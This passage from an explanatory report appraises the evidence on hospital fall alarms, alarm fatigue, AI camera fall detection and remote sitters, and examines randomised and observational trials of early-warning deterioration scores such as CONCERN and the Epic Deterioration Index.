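Encouraging nurses to use alarms raised their use to 64.41 days per 1,000 patient-days on the chosen wards, compared with 1.79 on the others. But among 27,672 patients there was no significant difference in falls, injuries from falls or the use of physical restraints.

Covinsky reports a higher raw fall rate on the alarm wards (5.76 falls per 1,000 patient-days) than on the others (4.56), but these figures don't account for the wards' starting rates. Shorr and colleagues compared the changes from those starting rates, which differed by 0.41 falls per 1,000 patient-days, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from −1.05 to 2.47. The risk ratio, where 1 means no difference, was 1.09, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.53.

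The interval allows for a difference of one fall per 1,000 patient-days in either direction, which is about a fifth of all the falls on these wards. Preventing a fifth of falls would be a meaningful benefit, so the data don't support Covinsky's conclusion that the trend "almost certainly rules out" such a benefit from these alarms.

Nita Kulkarni, a hospital physician at Northwestern University, objected that the trial was underpowered, or too small to reliably detect the intended effect, because more patients fell than expected in the baseline period. More falls usually make a given percentage reduction easier to detect, but they also make the rates vary more, which makes a difference in absolute numbers harder to detect. Shorr and colleagues acknowledged that the trial was slightly underpowered.

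A bigger problem is that alarms were used on only about 6% of patient-days on the alarm wards (64.41 per 1,000). Suppose that, without alarms, these patients would fall three times as often as the rest and account for about 17% of the ward's falls. If alarms prevented half of their falls, the ward's total would drop by only 8% or 9%, well within the trial's margin of error. The trial is therefore better evidence about a policy of encouraging alarms than about how an alarm affects the patient who has one.

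David Oliver, then England's national clinical director for older people's services, said at the time that the question was not settled.

### A sensor for each patient in Nottingham

Sahota, Drummond and colleagues (2013), in *REFINE (REducing Falls in In-patieNt Elderly)*, came closer to testing the alarm itself. They randomly assigned 1,839 patients individually, on three wards for older people in Nottingham, to have sensors on the bed and bedside chair or no sensors. The patients were nearly 85 on average. When a patient had been off the sensor for five seconds, the system paged a member of the nursing team with the patient's location. Each carer was responsible for at most five sensors at a time.

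Patients with sensors had 8.71 bedside falls per 1,000 bed days, compared with 9.84 for the others. After adjustment, the ratio of the two rates was 0.90, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.22, so the difference could easily be chance. In the sensor group, 24 falls caused minor injuries and two caused fractures, compared with 16 and three in the other group. These differences could also be chance. The average cost per patient was £7,199 with sensors and £6,400 without.

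Sahota and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 35% reduction in falls, a target based on their earlier study of a single ward, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. They counted only bedside falls, so the results would not include any falls the alarms helped prevent elsewhere, such as when a nurse caught up with a patient in the corridor. On the other hand, patients with and without sensors shared the same wards, so the alarms may have drawn staff away from those without.

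Some alerts had little chance of reaching anyone. The researchers recorded 120 equipment problems in about two years. In 40 of them, the sensor was disconnected or had no power. In 51, the pager was damaged, lost or otherwise faulty, and in another 29 a working pager was lying on a desk, in a drawer or at a staff member's home.

Pooling the trials hasn't settled whether alarms prevent falls. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, the plan for a later Australian trial, cites a 2018 Cochrane review that pooled two trials. The review's risk ratio for becoming a "faller" was 0.93, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.24, which includes both a large benefit and serious harm. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of clinical trials* reports, surprisingly, a 20% higher risk of falling with bed and chair sensors, while the Nottingham figures point slightly in the opposite direction. Considine,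 Berry and colleagues (2023) make a firmer statement in *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*, noting that no randomised trial of alarms alone had shown a significant effect on falls or injuries.

### What researchers have measured about alarm fatigue

Many people assume bed alarms fail because of alarm fatigue. Sahota and colleagues suspected that nurses could not reach patients in time, but did not report response times. Physiological monitors, which track vital signs and heart rhythm, provide better measurements.

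Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

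Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. Movement can cause false alarms. In one recording, probably made while the patient was brushing their teeth, six of the seven views of the heart's electrical activity seemed to show a dangerous rhythm, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat.

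One patient, whose heart produced a weak signal in most of the views, accounted for 45% of the alarms checked. The result still holds, because even if all of this patient's alarms were false, at least 79% of the remaining alarms were false too.

Many correct alarms also required no action. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can be fatal but often stops by itself. Drew and colleagues confirmed 168 alarms for it, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the length at which treatment guidelines call for drugs, and all 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, though three of the five had asked not to be resuscitated or had orders to that effect. A nurse who learns from the other 156 alarms that this sound can wait may respond too late to a life-threatening episode.

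Better settings would have prevented some of the alarms. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because their heart rate hovered just above the hospital's limit of 130. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the alarm for the irregular rhythm into a silent message. Staff had switched on pacemaker mode for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. Without it, the software can misclassify paced heartbeats as abnormal.

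Drew and colleagues counted and classified alarms but did not time how quickly staff responded to them. They describe a death that the press reported in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the heart stopped, and nobody on duty recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. That is a plausible interpretation of what the nurses remembered, but nobody had measured how they responded to alarms before that day.

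Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia used video from patients' rooms to time nurses' responses to alarms. The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015) reports their finding that nearly all alarms on ordinary wards needed no action. Nurses also responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could a busy shift, because a sick child can set off many alarms and keep the nurse away from other patients.

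The team's 2017 study accounted for more of these influences. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), the average response took over ten minutes, and fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. This time, the number of recent non-actionable alarms was not associated with nurses' response time. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists factors that did matter, including how long the nurse had been working, how ill the child was, how many patients the nurse had, and physical and mental fatigue.

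The slow responses are well documented, but their cause is less certain. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but lack evidence of how much. Counting alarms over a short period may also miss the effect. If nurses learn over months that alarms rarely mean anything, the number of alarms in the last two hours may make little difference to how quickly they respond.

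Some of the delay may be sensible. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) cites up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care. At that rate, a nurse with four patients would hear about 25 an hour, and running to each one would leave little time for anything else. If nurses go sooner to the sicker children, they are using what they know about the patients to decide which alarms to answer first. The risk is that they will respond late to a dangerous alarm from a child who seemed well.

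Alarm fatigue is probably not the main problem with bed alarms. The average response time of 65 seconds is far shorter than ten minutes, even allowing for the different hospitals and methods, which suggests that nurses take these alarms seriously. But even if nurses halved that time, they would still arrive half a minute after the patient got up. Eliminating every false alarm would save nurses a lot of walking but might prevent few falls.

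The Nottingham trial provides very weak evidence of alarm fatigue. With sensors, the risk of a first fall was 40% lower in the first two days and 36% higher after five days, though neither difference was statistically significant. Nurses may have learned to discount alarms from particular patients, but with so few falls, chance is at least as good an explanation.

### Sleep, movement and using fewer alarms

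Bed alarms can also harm patients who would never have fallen. Hospital patients lose strength quickly when they stay in bed, and Covinsky warns that restricting their movement can increase the risk of new disability. If getting up sets off a loud noise and a nurse tells the patient to sit down, the patient may stop trying. He also points out that staff generally don't ask older patients for permission to use the alarms.

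US regulators recognise this danger in nursing homes. According to UC Davis' *De-Implementing Fall Prevention Alarms in Hospitals*, the federal agency that runs Medicare regulates fall alarms in nursing homes as it does physical restraints. It tells inspectors that homes should use the alarms only when medically necessary and keep reassessing the need. In US hospitals, more than a third of patients have a fall alarm. Hospitals have a financial motive to be seen preventing falls, since Medicare stopped paying the extra cost of treating injuries from falls in hospital in 2008.

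In a ten-month trial on 18 wards in Melbourne, Pu and colleagues tested whether hospitals can safely remove bed-exit alarms. All the wards began with their usual alarms, then switched in random order to using either fewer or none. Staff could still use an alarm if they judged it essential.

The researchers asked whether removing alarms would make falls unacceptably more common. A committee of managers and clinicians from the hospitals voted to define an unacceptable increase as two falls per 1,000 bed days. Reducing alarms narrowly passed this test, but eliminating them did not, because the researchers could not rule out an increase of up to 3.68. The estimated increases were much smaller, at 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed days with fewer alarms and 0.90 with none, and neither was statistically significant.

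The finding that fewer alarms kept falls within the committee's limit is only partly reassuring. These wards started with about ten falls per 1,000 bed days, and the limit would have allowed a fifth more. The wards also often missed their alarm targets. Those assigned to reduce alarms were within the intended range in 22 of 45 monthly measurements, and those assigned to eliminate them had none in 29 of 45. When wards don't fully change their practice, the results before and after look more alike, which makes it easier to conclude that the change did no harm.

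The trial did provide experimental evidence about sleep, from questionnaires completed by 1,319 patients. Patients on wards that had eliminated alarms reported fewer nights disturbed by alarms, but they did not rate their sleep as better overall, perhaps because many other things wake patients in hospitals.

The Alarm with Care trial, led from the University of Florida, is studying how to get hospitals to use fewer alarms. It randomly assigns 30 US hospital wards to more or less intensive coaching. Every ward gets staff education, feedback on its alarm use, and respected colleagues who argue for the change. The trial's entry on Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, lists monthly measurements of alarm use and patient falls over 30 months. ClinicalTrialsFind's *Choosing Wisely* gives 30 March 2026 as the completion date for the main measurements, but no results seem to have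 appeared by early December.

Because every ward gets some coaching, the trial will mainly show whether extra coaching reduces alarm use further. It may provide less evidence on whether alarms prevent falls, unless the two groups use alarms at very different rates.

Staff will probably want something to replace the alarms. Turner, Al Taweel and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting and tailoring implementation strategies for deimplementing fall prevention alarms*, asked 90 people working on fall prevention at 13 US hospitals what would help. Two important but underused ideas were hiring mobility technicians, whose job includes preventing falls, and tailoring precautions to each patient instead of applying them to everyone. An alarm only alerts staff that a patient may need help, while a technician can help the patient to the toilet before they try to go alone.

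### AI cameras and remote sitters

Many hospitals are buying more sophisticated monitoring. *Ardent Expands AI Virtual Nursing in 2,000 Hospital Rooms* describes plans by Ardent Health, which runs 30 US hospitals, to install a system that includes fall detection and prevention. Unlike a pad, a camera can capture a patient preparing to get up, but this gives staff more time only if the software is designed to detect those movements.

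Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, studied a cancer and blood disease ward in South Korea. Ceiling cameras sent video to machine-learning software, which alerted the nurses' station when a patient was lying or sitting on the floor, squatting or bending at the waist. In a performance test, the system detected 99.7% of falls and sent an alert in about a hundredth of a second, but several of the postures that trigger an alert occur only after the patient has fallen.

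The researchers matched 3,002 admissions from before the cameras with 3,002 from afterwards. There were 20 falls before and 17 after, or 1.286 and 1.017 per 1,000 patient-days. After adjustment for weight and fall risk, the odds of falling were 1.476 times as high with the cameras, with an interval from 0.649 to 3.596, so the study can't show whether the cameras increased or reduced falls. Falls causing injury rose from four to six, which is too few to interpret. The ward generally didn't admit the patients most likely to fall, and Covid-19 had disrupted the earlier period. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system.

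An Italian camera system sent alerts earlier, when a patient moved their legs out of bed. *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients* (Gervasi, Perego and colleagues, 2025) compared monitored and unmonitored stays among 362 patients on two kinds of ward in Bergamo over three months. Patients fell five times with monitoring and 15 times without, or about 2.8 and 6.7 falls per 1,000 patient-days. Staff had tended to put patients at higher risk in the monitored beds, which should have made the cameras look less effective. After adjustment, the researchers reported a 79% lower risk of falling with monitoring.

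That estimate is too good to accept as it stands, because the adjusted model fitted ten terms to only 20 falls. The paper also gives two intervals for the unadjusted ratio of 0.43. The plain calculation gives 0.12 to 1.24, which is compatible with no effect, while a statistical correction gives 0.25 to 0.72. The correction is supposed to allow for data that vary more than expected, but here it narrowed the interval. The cameras may well have helped, but the study is too small to show by how much.

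In all five monitored falls, the system recognised the risk and alerted the nurses, but they could not get there in time. Earlier warning may still have saved other patients from falling.

Remote sitters can shorten that step. A sitter watches video of 12 to 15 patients from a central room, and can speak to a patient through a loudspeaker or call the ward nurse. The sitter can immediately tell a patient to sit back down, even when the nurse is far away, though this will help less if the patient is confused or deaf. Human sitters may also notice that a patient is restless or looking for the toilet before the patient tries to get up. However, attention tends to decline during work like watching a dozen screens for a whole shift.

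The evidence for sitters is promising but comes mostly from comparisons over time. Lee and colleagues summarise one hospital programme in which falls dropped from 3.93 to 3.37 per 1,000 patient-days, with no test of statistical significance. In another, falls causing injury dropped by 39% but total falls did not change. A third combined sitters with AI that highlighted shifts in a patient's centre of gravity, and reported 59% fewer falls and fewer sitter hours. The combination makes sense because the software directs the sitter's attention and the sitter can then speak to the patient, but it needs a randomised trial before hospitals rely on a figure like 59%.

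Massachusetts General Hospital has finished a non-randomised controlled study of cameras. According to the registration on Syfrah (2024), one ward used cameras that predict patients' movements, another used an algorithm that screened health records for fall risk, a third used both, and a fourth continued usual care. The study ran from September 2024 to September 2025 and planned to include 5,350 participants. The record, last updated in May 2026, contains no results. Because only one ward used each approach, the effect of the cameras will be hard to separate from differences between the wards.

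## Early-warning systems for hospital patients who are getting worse

Hospital patients whose hearts stop or who need intensive care have often been getting worse for hours or days. Early-warning systems are meant to detect this decline early by combining information from a patient's record into a score for the risk of an emergency. Older systems add up points for abnormal vital signs, while many newer ones use machine learning. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, describes the results of systems based on physiological measurements as mixed.

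These systems also differ in how staff learn about the risk. Some show a coloured icon or display that staff have to look at, some alert the patient's nurse, and some send a message straight to the hospital's emergency team.

### A score built from nurses' concern

Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and colleagues developed CONCERN, a machine-learning system that analyses how nurses check on patients and what they record. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, nurses who are worried about a patient change how they take that patient's measurements.

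Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives two examples of nurses changing a patient's routine care. A nurse may take vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires them only every six. Or a nurse may hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is around 60 when it is usually around 90. A rate of 60 is normal for most people, so an alarm with a fixed threshold would probably not sound.

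Every hour, the software uses the previous 24 hours of a patient's records to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. It puts a green, yellow or red icon on the list of patients that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can double-click the icon to see what produced the estimate and how it has changed. The icon makes no sound and nobody has to dismiss it, so it adds little to alarm fatigue.

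The nurse often suspects a problem already, but the rest of the team may not know. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that staff rarely look at the comments nurses leave in electronic records. With paper records, a worried nurse could put a coloured sheet at the front of the chart, but electronic records have no good equivalent. CONCERN therefore helps mainly by alerting the team to a problem that a nurse already suspects.

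Relying on nurses' concern also limits the system. If no nurse is worried, the records will probably look routine and the icon may stay green, which could reassure a doctor who would otherwise have checked on the patient. On a badly understaffed ward, a worried nurse may not have time for extra checks. If a hospital gave every patient a wearable monitor that automatically added readings to the record, frequent measurements would no longer be a sign of concern.

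Nurses might also change their record-keeping in response to the scores, so the researchers had planned to update the software every three months. After an analysis partway through the trial, they concluded that it didn't need updating.

### The CONCERN trial

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four US hospitals to show the icon or not. Each of the two health systems took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

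| First event during the stay | CONCERN (33,024 admissions) | Usual care (27,869 admissions) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.843 (0.658 to 1.080) |

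The raw death rate was 42% lower with CONCERN, a difference of about one death per 250 admissions. The main result is a 35.6% reduction, because it uses a hazard ratio, which compares the risk of dying per hour in hospital. Patients in the CONCERN group went home sooner, so they spent less time at risk of dying there. Allowing for their shorter stays brings the 42% down to about 37%. The researchers also adjusted for age, other illnesses, time in intensive care and several other factors, which hardly changed the result. The usual-care group had slightly more long-term illness, but on these figures that doesn't explain the difference in deaths.

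The average stay was 6.6 days with CONCERN and 7.2 days without. The preprint reports this as an 11.2% reduction, but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6%. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was slightly less common with CONCERN. Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly.

The mortality result excludes deaths that followed another event in the table, because each admission counted only once, under whichever event came first. The four events and the patients discharged without any of them add up exactly to the total number of admissions in each group. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer.

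Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter, which Rossetti and colleagues plausibly interpret as a sign of earlier rescue. But some patients who would have died on the ward may instead have died in intensive care, which would reduce the number of counted deaths without saving them.

The adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths than expected in the CONCERN group and roughly 100 more transfers to intensive care. The change in counting could explain the whole benefit only if almost all the extra patients transferred died in intensive care and would otherwise have died on the ward. That is unlikely, so CONCERN probably prevented some deaths. But the reduction in all deaths could be well below a third. Counting every death in hospital, including those after a transfer, would show the actual reduction.

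The exclusions could also have favoured CONCERN. The trial excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate, or to give only comfort care, before any of the events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the trial would have excluded more dying patients from the CONCERN group. Randomisation can't prevent this, because the exclusions happen after the wards have been assigned.

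The interval around the mortality result is also surprisingly narrow. The researchers randomised only 74 units, yet the interval is almost exactly as wide as if they had randomised every patient separately. They say their analysis accounted for randomising by unit, but wards differ in staff and habits as well as patients, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

Even so, this is much better evidence than most early-warning systems have. The trial was large and randomized, and it ran during the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of staff. The result needs repeating elsewhere, especially where nurses have different rules for record-keeping.

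### A risk display on a cardiology floor

A second randomised trial of a passive display was less encouraging. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested CoMET, which shows staff a continuously updated estimate of each patient's risk. The trial found no change in its primary outcome, the measure chosen in advance as the main test.

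The trial's plan, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, describes an 85-bed cardiology floor with the display in randomly chosen rooms. Staff were also to record the score for patients in those rooms and mention it on ward rounds. Patients in both groups had ordinary heart and breathing monitors whenever a doctor ordered them.

Clinicians then moved 11% of the patients into or out of beds with the display. This makes the result hard to interpret, because such moves aren't random. Clinicians may move a patient because they are worried about that patient, or because the patient is doing well and somebody else needs the bed.

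Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients start in beds with a display and 1,000 in ordinary beds. The display has no effect, and 50 patients in each group will deteriorate. Before that happens, worried staff move 20 of the 50 in ordinary beds to beds with a display.

The researchers could stop following patients once they move, which statisticians call censoring. They would then count 50 events with the display and 30 without, and a useless display would look harmful. Counting each event in the bed where it happened would be even more misleading, with 70 events against 30. Censoring gives a fair comparison only if the patients who leave have the same risk as similar patients who stay.

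Counting everyone by their first bed gives the right answer here, 50 against 50. But if the display worked, 20 of the sickest patients from the ordinary beds would have benefited from it, and the trial would underestimate its effect. If staff instead moved the patients they were most worried about away from the display, censoring would make the display look better than it was.

Patients who deteriorate are usually a small minority, so even the 11% of patients moved could include most of them.

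The trial may also have hidden a benefit because both kinds of bed were on the same floor. If the display made staff more watchful in general, patients without it would have benefited too. Cardiology staff already watch heart rate and breathing for signs of trouble, so a score may have added little to what they knew. The trial is reasonable evidence against a large benefit from a display on a similar floor, but weak evidence that such displays never help.

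Spaeder, Lee and colleagues studied the same software in a children's intensive care unit (*Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*). Cardiac arrests decreased after the unit introduced the software, but not by a statistically significant amount. Staff got the child's heart beating again in a larger share of arrests. These results don't settle whether the software helps, partly because the study only compared the periods before and after its introduction.

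### Messages sent straight to the emergency team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sent its warnings directly to the emergency teams, also called rapid response teams. Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026.

According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the researchers used the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score built into a widely used electronic record system. The software recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. It automatically notified the team when a patient reached the highest risk category.

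The study included 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that the hospitals ranged from large academic centres to community hospitals without trainee doctors. Deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% of high-risk patients before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. The share of stays with an emergency team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

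The rise in calls is important because ward staff often don't call the team even when a patient meets the criteria. A message sent directly to the team doesn't depend on staff making that call. But even with automatic messages, more than 60% of high-risk stays had no recorded team call, so the message did not always lead to a full emergency response.

The fall in deaths is harder to attribute to the messages. Based on the raw percentages, the odds of death fell by 24%, but after adjustment for patients' risk they fell by 18%. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from treating lower-risk patients.

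The pilot's timing is another problem. It began in May 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. If the earlier period reached back into the pandemic, deaths would probably have fallen without any new software. A comparison with hospitals that didn't use the system over the same months would have been useful.

The mix of high-risk patients may also have changed, because the score determined who counted as high-risk. Suppose that 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died before the change. Afterwards, nurses trained to use the system measure vital signs more often, and 331 more patients, with milder illness, briefly cross the threshold. If 5% of them die, mortality among high-risk patients falls from 23.1% to about 18.6%, even though nobody has been saved. Adjusting for risk would remove some of this effect, but perhaps not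 all. A fall in deaths among all hospital patients would be more convincing, because it wouldn't depend on who crossed the threshold. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group's early figures showed a 15% fall in inpatient mortality six months after the full rollout, but this was also a comparison over time.

The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Per 1,000 high-risk stays, about 122 more had a team call and, after adjustment, about 33 fewer ended in death. If the additional calls caused the whole reduction in deaths, roughly one in four would have saved a life, which would be remarkable for a team that also receives false alerts. Part of the reduction could instead have come from earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway, or from changes unrelated to the calls.

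The researchers attribute the benefit to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the records and automatic messages. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said it came from "the partnership around the algorithm". A hospital that bought the software without the training and the emergency teams could not expect the same result.

The emergency teams could also have reduced deaths in hospital without reducing deaths overall, by identifying more dying patients and helping them to go home or to a hospice. Those patients may well have preferred this, but deaths within 30 days, wherever they happened, would be a better measure of lives saved.

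### Comparisons without randomisation

In 2024, Amol Verma and colleagues reported on CHARTWatch, a machine-learning system that alerted staff on the general medicine wards of St Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The death rate among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% before the system was introduced to 1.6% while it was in use. On other wards at the hospital, which did not use CHARTWatch, the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. The system's possible benefit was therefore about 0.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The pandemic also overlapped with most of the period when CHARTWatch was in use.

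Comparing patients within the same period avoids that problem but can introduce others. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports on 2,906 patients whose risk score had set off an alert. Of the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest.

The researchers adjusted for some differences between the groups, but their comparison could still make a worthless alert look useful. Staff chose which alerts to act on, and they may have left alone patients whom they thought they could not help. Timing also biases the comparison, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, was counted in the group that had no response.

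A study of wearable monitors at Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist in North Carolina has a less obvious version of the same problem. *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* compared 1,329 patients who wore monitors with 1,854 similar patients who had only the usual checks by nurses. The monitors alerted the patient's nurse when a vital sign crossed a fixed threshold. Patients without monitors had 2.79 times the odds of dying in hospital or going to intensive care (95% interval 1.89 to 4.25).

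Most of that difference was in how many patients went to intensive care, 5.7% of those without monitors and 1.9% of those with them. Only 22 patients died, so the difference in deaths could easily be chance. Patients went to whichever ward had a free bed, regardless of their condition, which makes the comparison fairer than many.

However, patients counted as monitored only if they had worn the device for at least 12 hours, so the group excluded anyone who went to intensive care six hours after reaching a monitored ward. The paper gives no equivalent rule for patients without monitors. The most unstable patients could therefore have been left out of the monitored group but kept in the unmonitored one.

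The researchers also could not match patients by their diagnosis on admission, so one group may have had more cases of severe pneumonia, for example. The groups also differed in when they were in hospital. After a problem with the monitoring server, few patients wore monitors from late 2018. Even after matching, 89% of the monitored patients came from the first nine months of 2018, compared with 75% of the others.

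The paper also cites a national study in which 2.5% of medical and surgical patients with ordinary checks had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The rate among monitored patients at Wake Forest was close to that, while the rate among those without monitors was more than twice as high. The hospitals in the national study differed from Wake Forest, but the comparison suggests that the unmonitored patients may have been unusually ill, rather than that the monitors were unusually protective.

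The randomised trial by Khanna and colleagues, in which working alerts reduced the time patients spent with low oxygen, used the same device at the same hospital as the matched study, but in surgical patients. The difference in transfers to intensive care was much smaller than in the matched study and could be due to chance, as could the difference in the number of patients who needed an emergency team call (33 against 44). Khanna and colleagues also describe a Danish trial of 400 patients in which continuous monitoring with AI reduced the time with low oxygen by an average of 47 minutes a day. Both trials suggest that wearable monitors improve oxygen levels, but neither is strong evidence that they prevent deaths.

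A much larger trial at King Abdulaziz Medical City in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, may provide that evidence. According to Syfrah, the hospital planned to include 13,160 patients and have wards adopt wireless monitoring in random order. Staff use the monitors for patients with a high warning score, patients the clinical team is worried about, and patients who have just left intensive care or needed the emergency team. Alarms go to the ward's charge nurse, and a critical care nurse watches the system day and night.

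The trial's main outcome combines death in hospital, cardiac arrest, and the need for a breathing tube or for drugs to raise blood pressure. The trial began in February 2026 and was due to finish on 1 December. Its registration, last updated in February, listed it as recruiting, and no results seem to have appeared.

The trial likely shares a weakness with the Memphis trial of bed alarms. All adult patients on the wards are eligible, but only those at higher risk wear a monitor. If the researchers count outcomes for everyone, patients who never wore the device will dilute any measured benefit.

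### Who receives the warning

Two trials in St Louis tested alerts to nurses and messages to emergency teams. The evidence may not fit a simple explanation in which displays fail because staff overlook them, alerts fail because nurses are busy, and messages to emergency teams succeed.

In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), real-time alerts identified patients at very high risk. Of the patients with an alert, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of those without. But telling a nurse about the alert did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care.

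*A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) then sent alerts to the emergency team instead. Deaths and transfers to intensive care were about the same whether the team received the alerts or the researchers hid them, though patients whose alerts reached the team had somewhat shorter stays. The trial had only 571 patients, so it could have missed a worthwhile reduction in deaths.

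| System | How staff learned of the risk | Type of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Icon for nurses and doctors | Wards assigned at random | Fewer deaths as a first event |
| CoMET, cardiology floor | Display, with the score mentioned on rounds | Rooms assigned at random | No change in the primary outcome |
| St Louis, 2013 | Alert to a nurse | Controlled trial | No fewer deaths |
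| St Louis, 2014 | Alert to the emergency team | Patients assigned at random | No clear difference in deaths |
| RWJBarnabas | Message to the emergency team | Before and after | Fewer deaths among high-risk patients |

How a warning reaches staff doesn't by itself explain these results. The best randomised evidence of fewer deaths comes from a silent icon, which should be the easiest kind of warning to miss. Messages to emergency teams did well in a before-and-after study, but not in the small randomised trial.

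Another randomised trial suggests that ordinary alerts on wards can help. Critical Care Reviews describes a study in five Saudi hospitals in which wards switched in random order from hidden to visible sepsis alerts. After adjustment, patients were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. The pandemic began during the study, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of the alerts from other changes over time. A sepsis alert has an advantage over a general risk score because it points staff towards particular treatments, such as antibiotics.

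Trial size probably explains some of the disagreement. To reliably detect a fall in deaths from 0.95% to 0.55%, a trial would need about 7,300 patients in each group, and more if it randomised whole wards. Few trials are that large, and a smaller one can easily produce the same result whether or not the system saves lives.

Whether a warning tells staff something new may matter more than how it reaches them. A nurse who has just measured a low blood pressure learns little from a score based on that measurement. CONCERN gives doctors information that nurses had but the doctors may not have seen. Its researchers also say it identifies patients up to 42 hours earlier than other systems, which gives staff time to notice a silent icon. These differences could plausibly explain CONCERN's better result, but the trial didn't test it against a score based on vital signs.

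A more accurate warning score doesn't guarantee better outcomes for patients. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores at seven hospitals in Connecticut and found that the Epic score, which RWJBarnabas uses in New Jersey, ranked patients less accurately than NEWS, a points system that nurses can work out on paper. If the fall in deaths in New Jersey was real, the hospitals' organised response to warnings probably contributed more than the score's accuracy.

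*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated the same Epic score at Stanford, where an alert prompted a nurse and a doctor to review the patient together. The researchers compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should have been similar in other ways. The combined risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. This design is stronger than a before-and-after study, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

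At Stanford, fewer emergency calls counted as a benefit, while at RWJBarnabas more calls were part of the plan. The Wake Forest researchers treated a transfer to intensive care as a bad outcome, while the CONCERN researchers treated additional transfers as a sign of earlier rescue. Both views can be right, because a patient may avoid intensive care after early treatment on the ward, or survive because staff transferred them in time. But a hospital can't tell from the number of calls or transfers alone whether its system is working. It needs to count deaths, including deaths after a transfer or soon after discharge.

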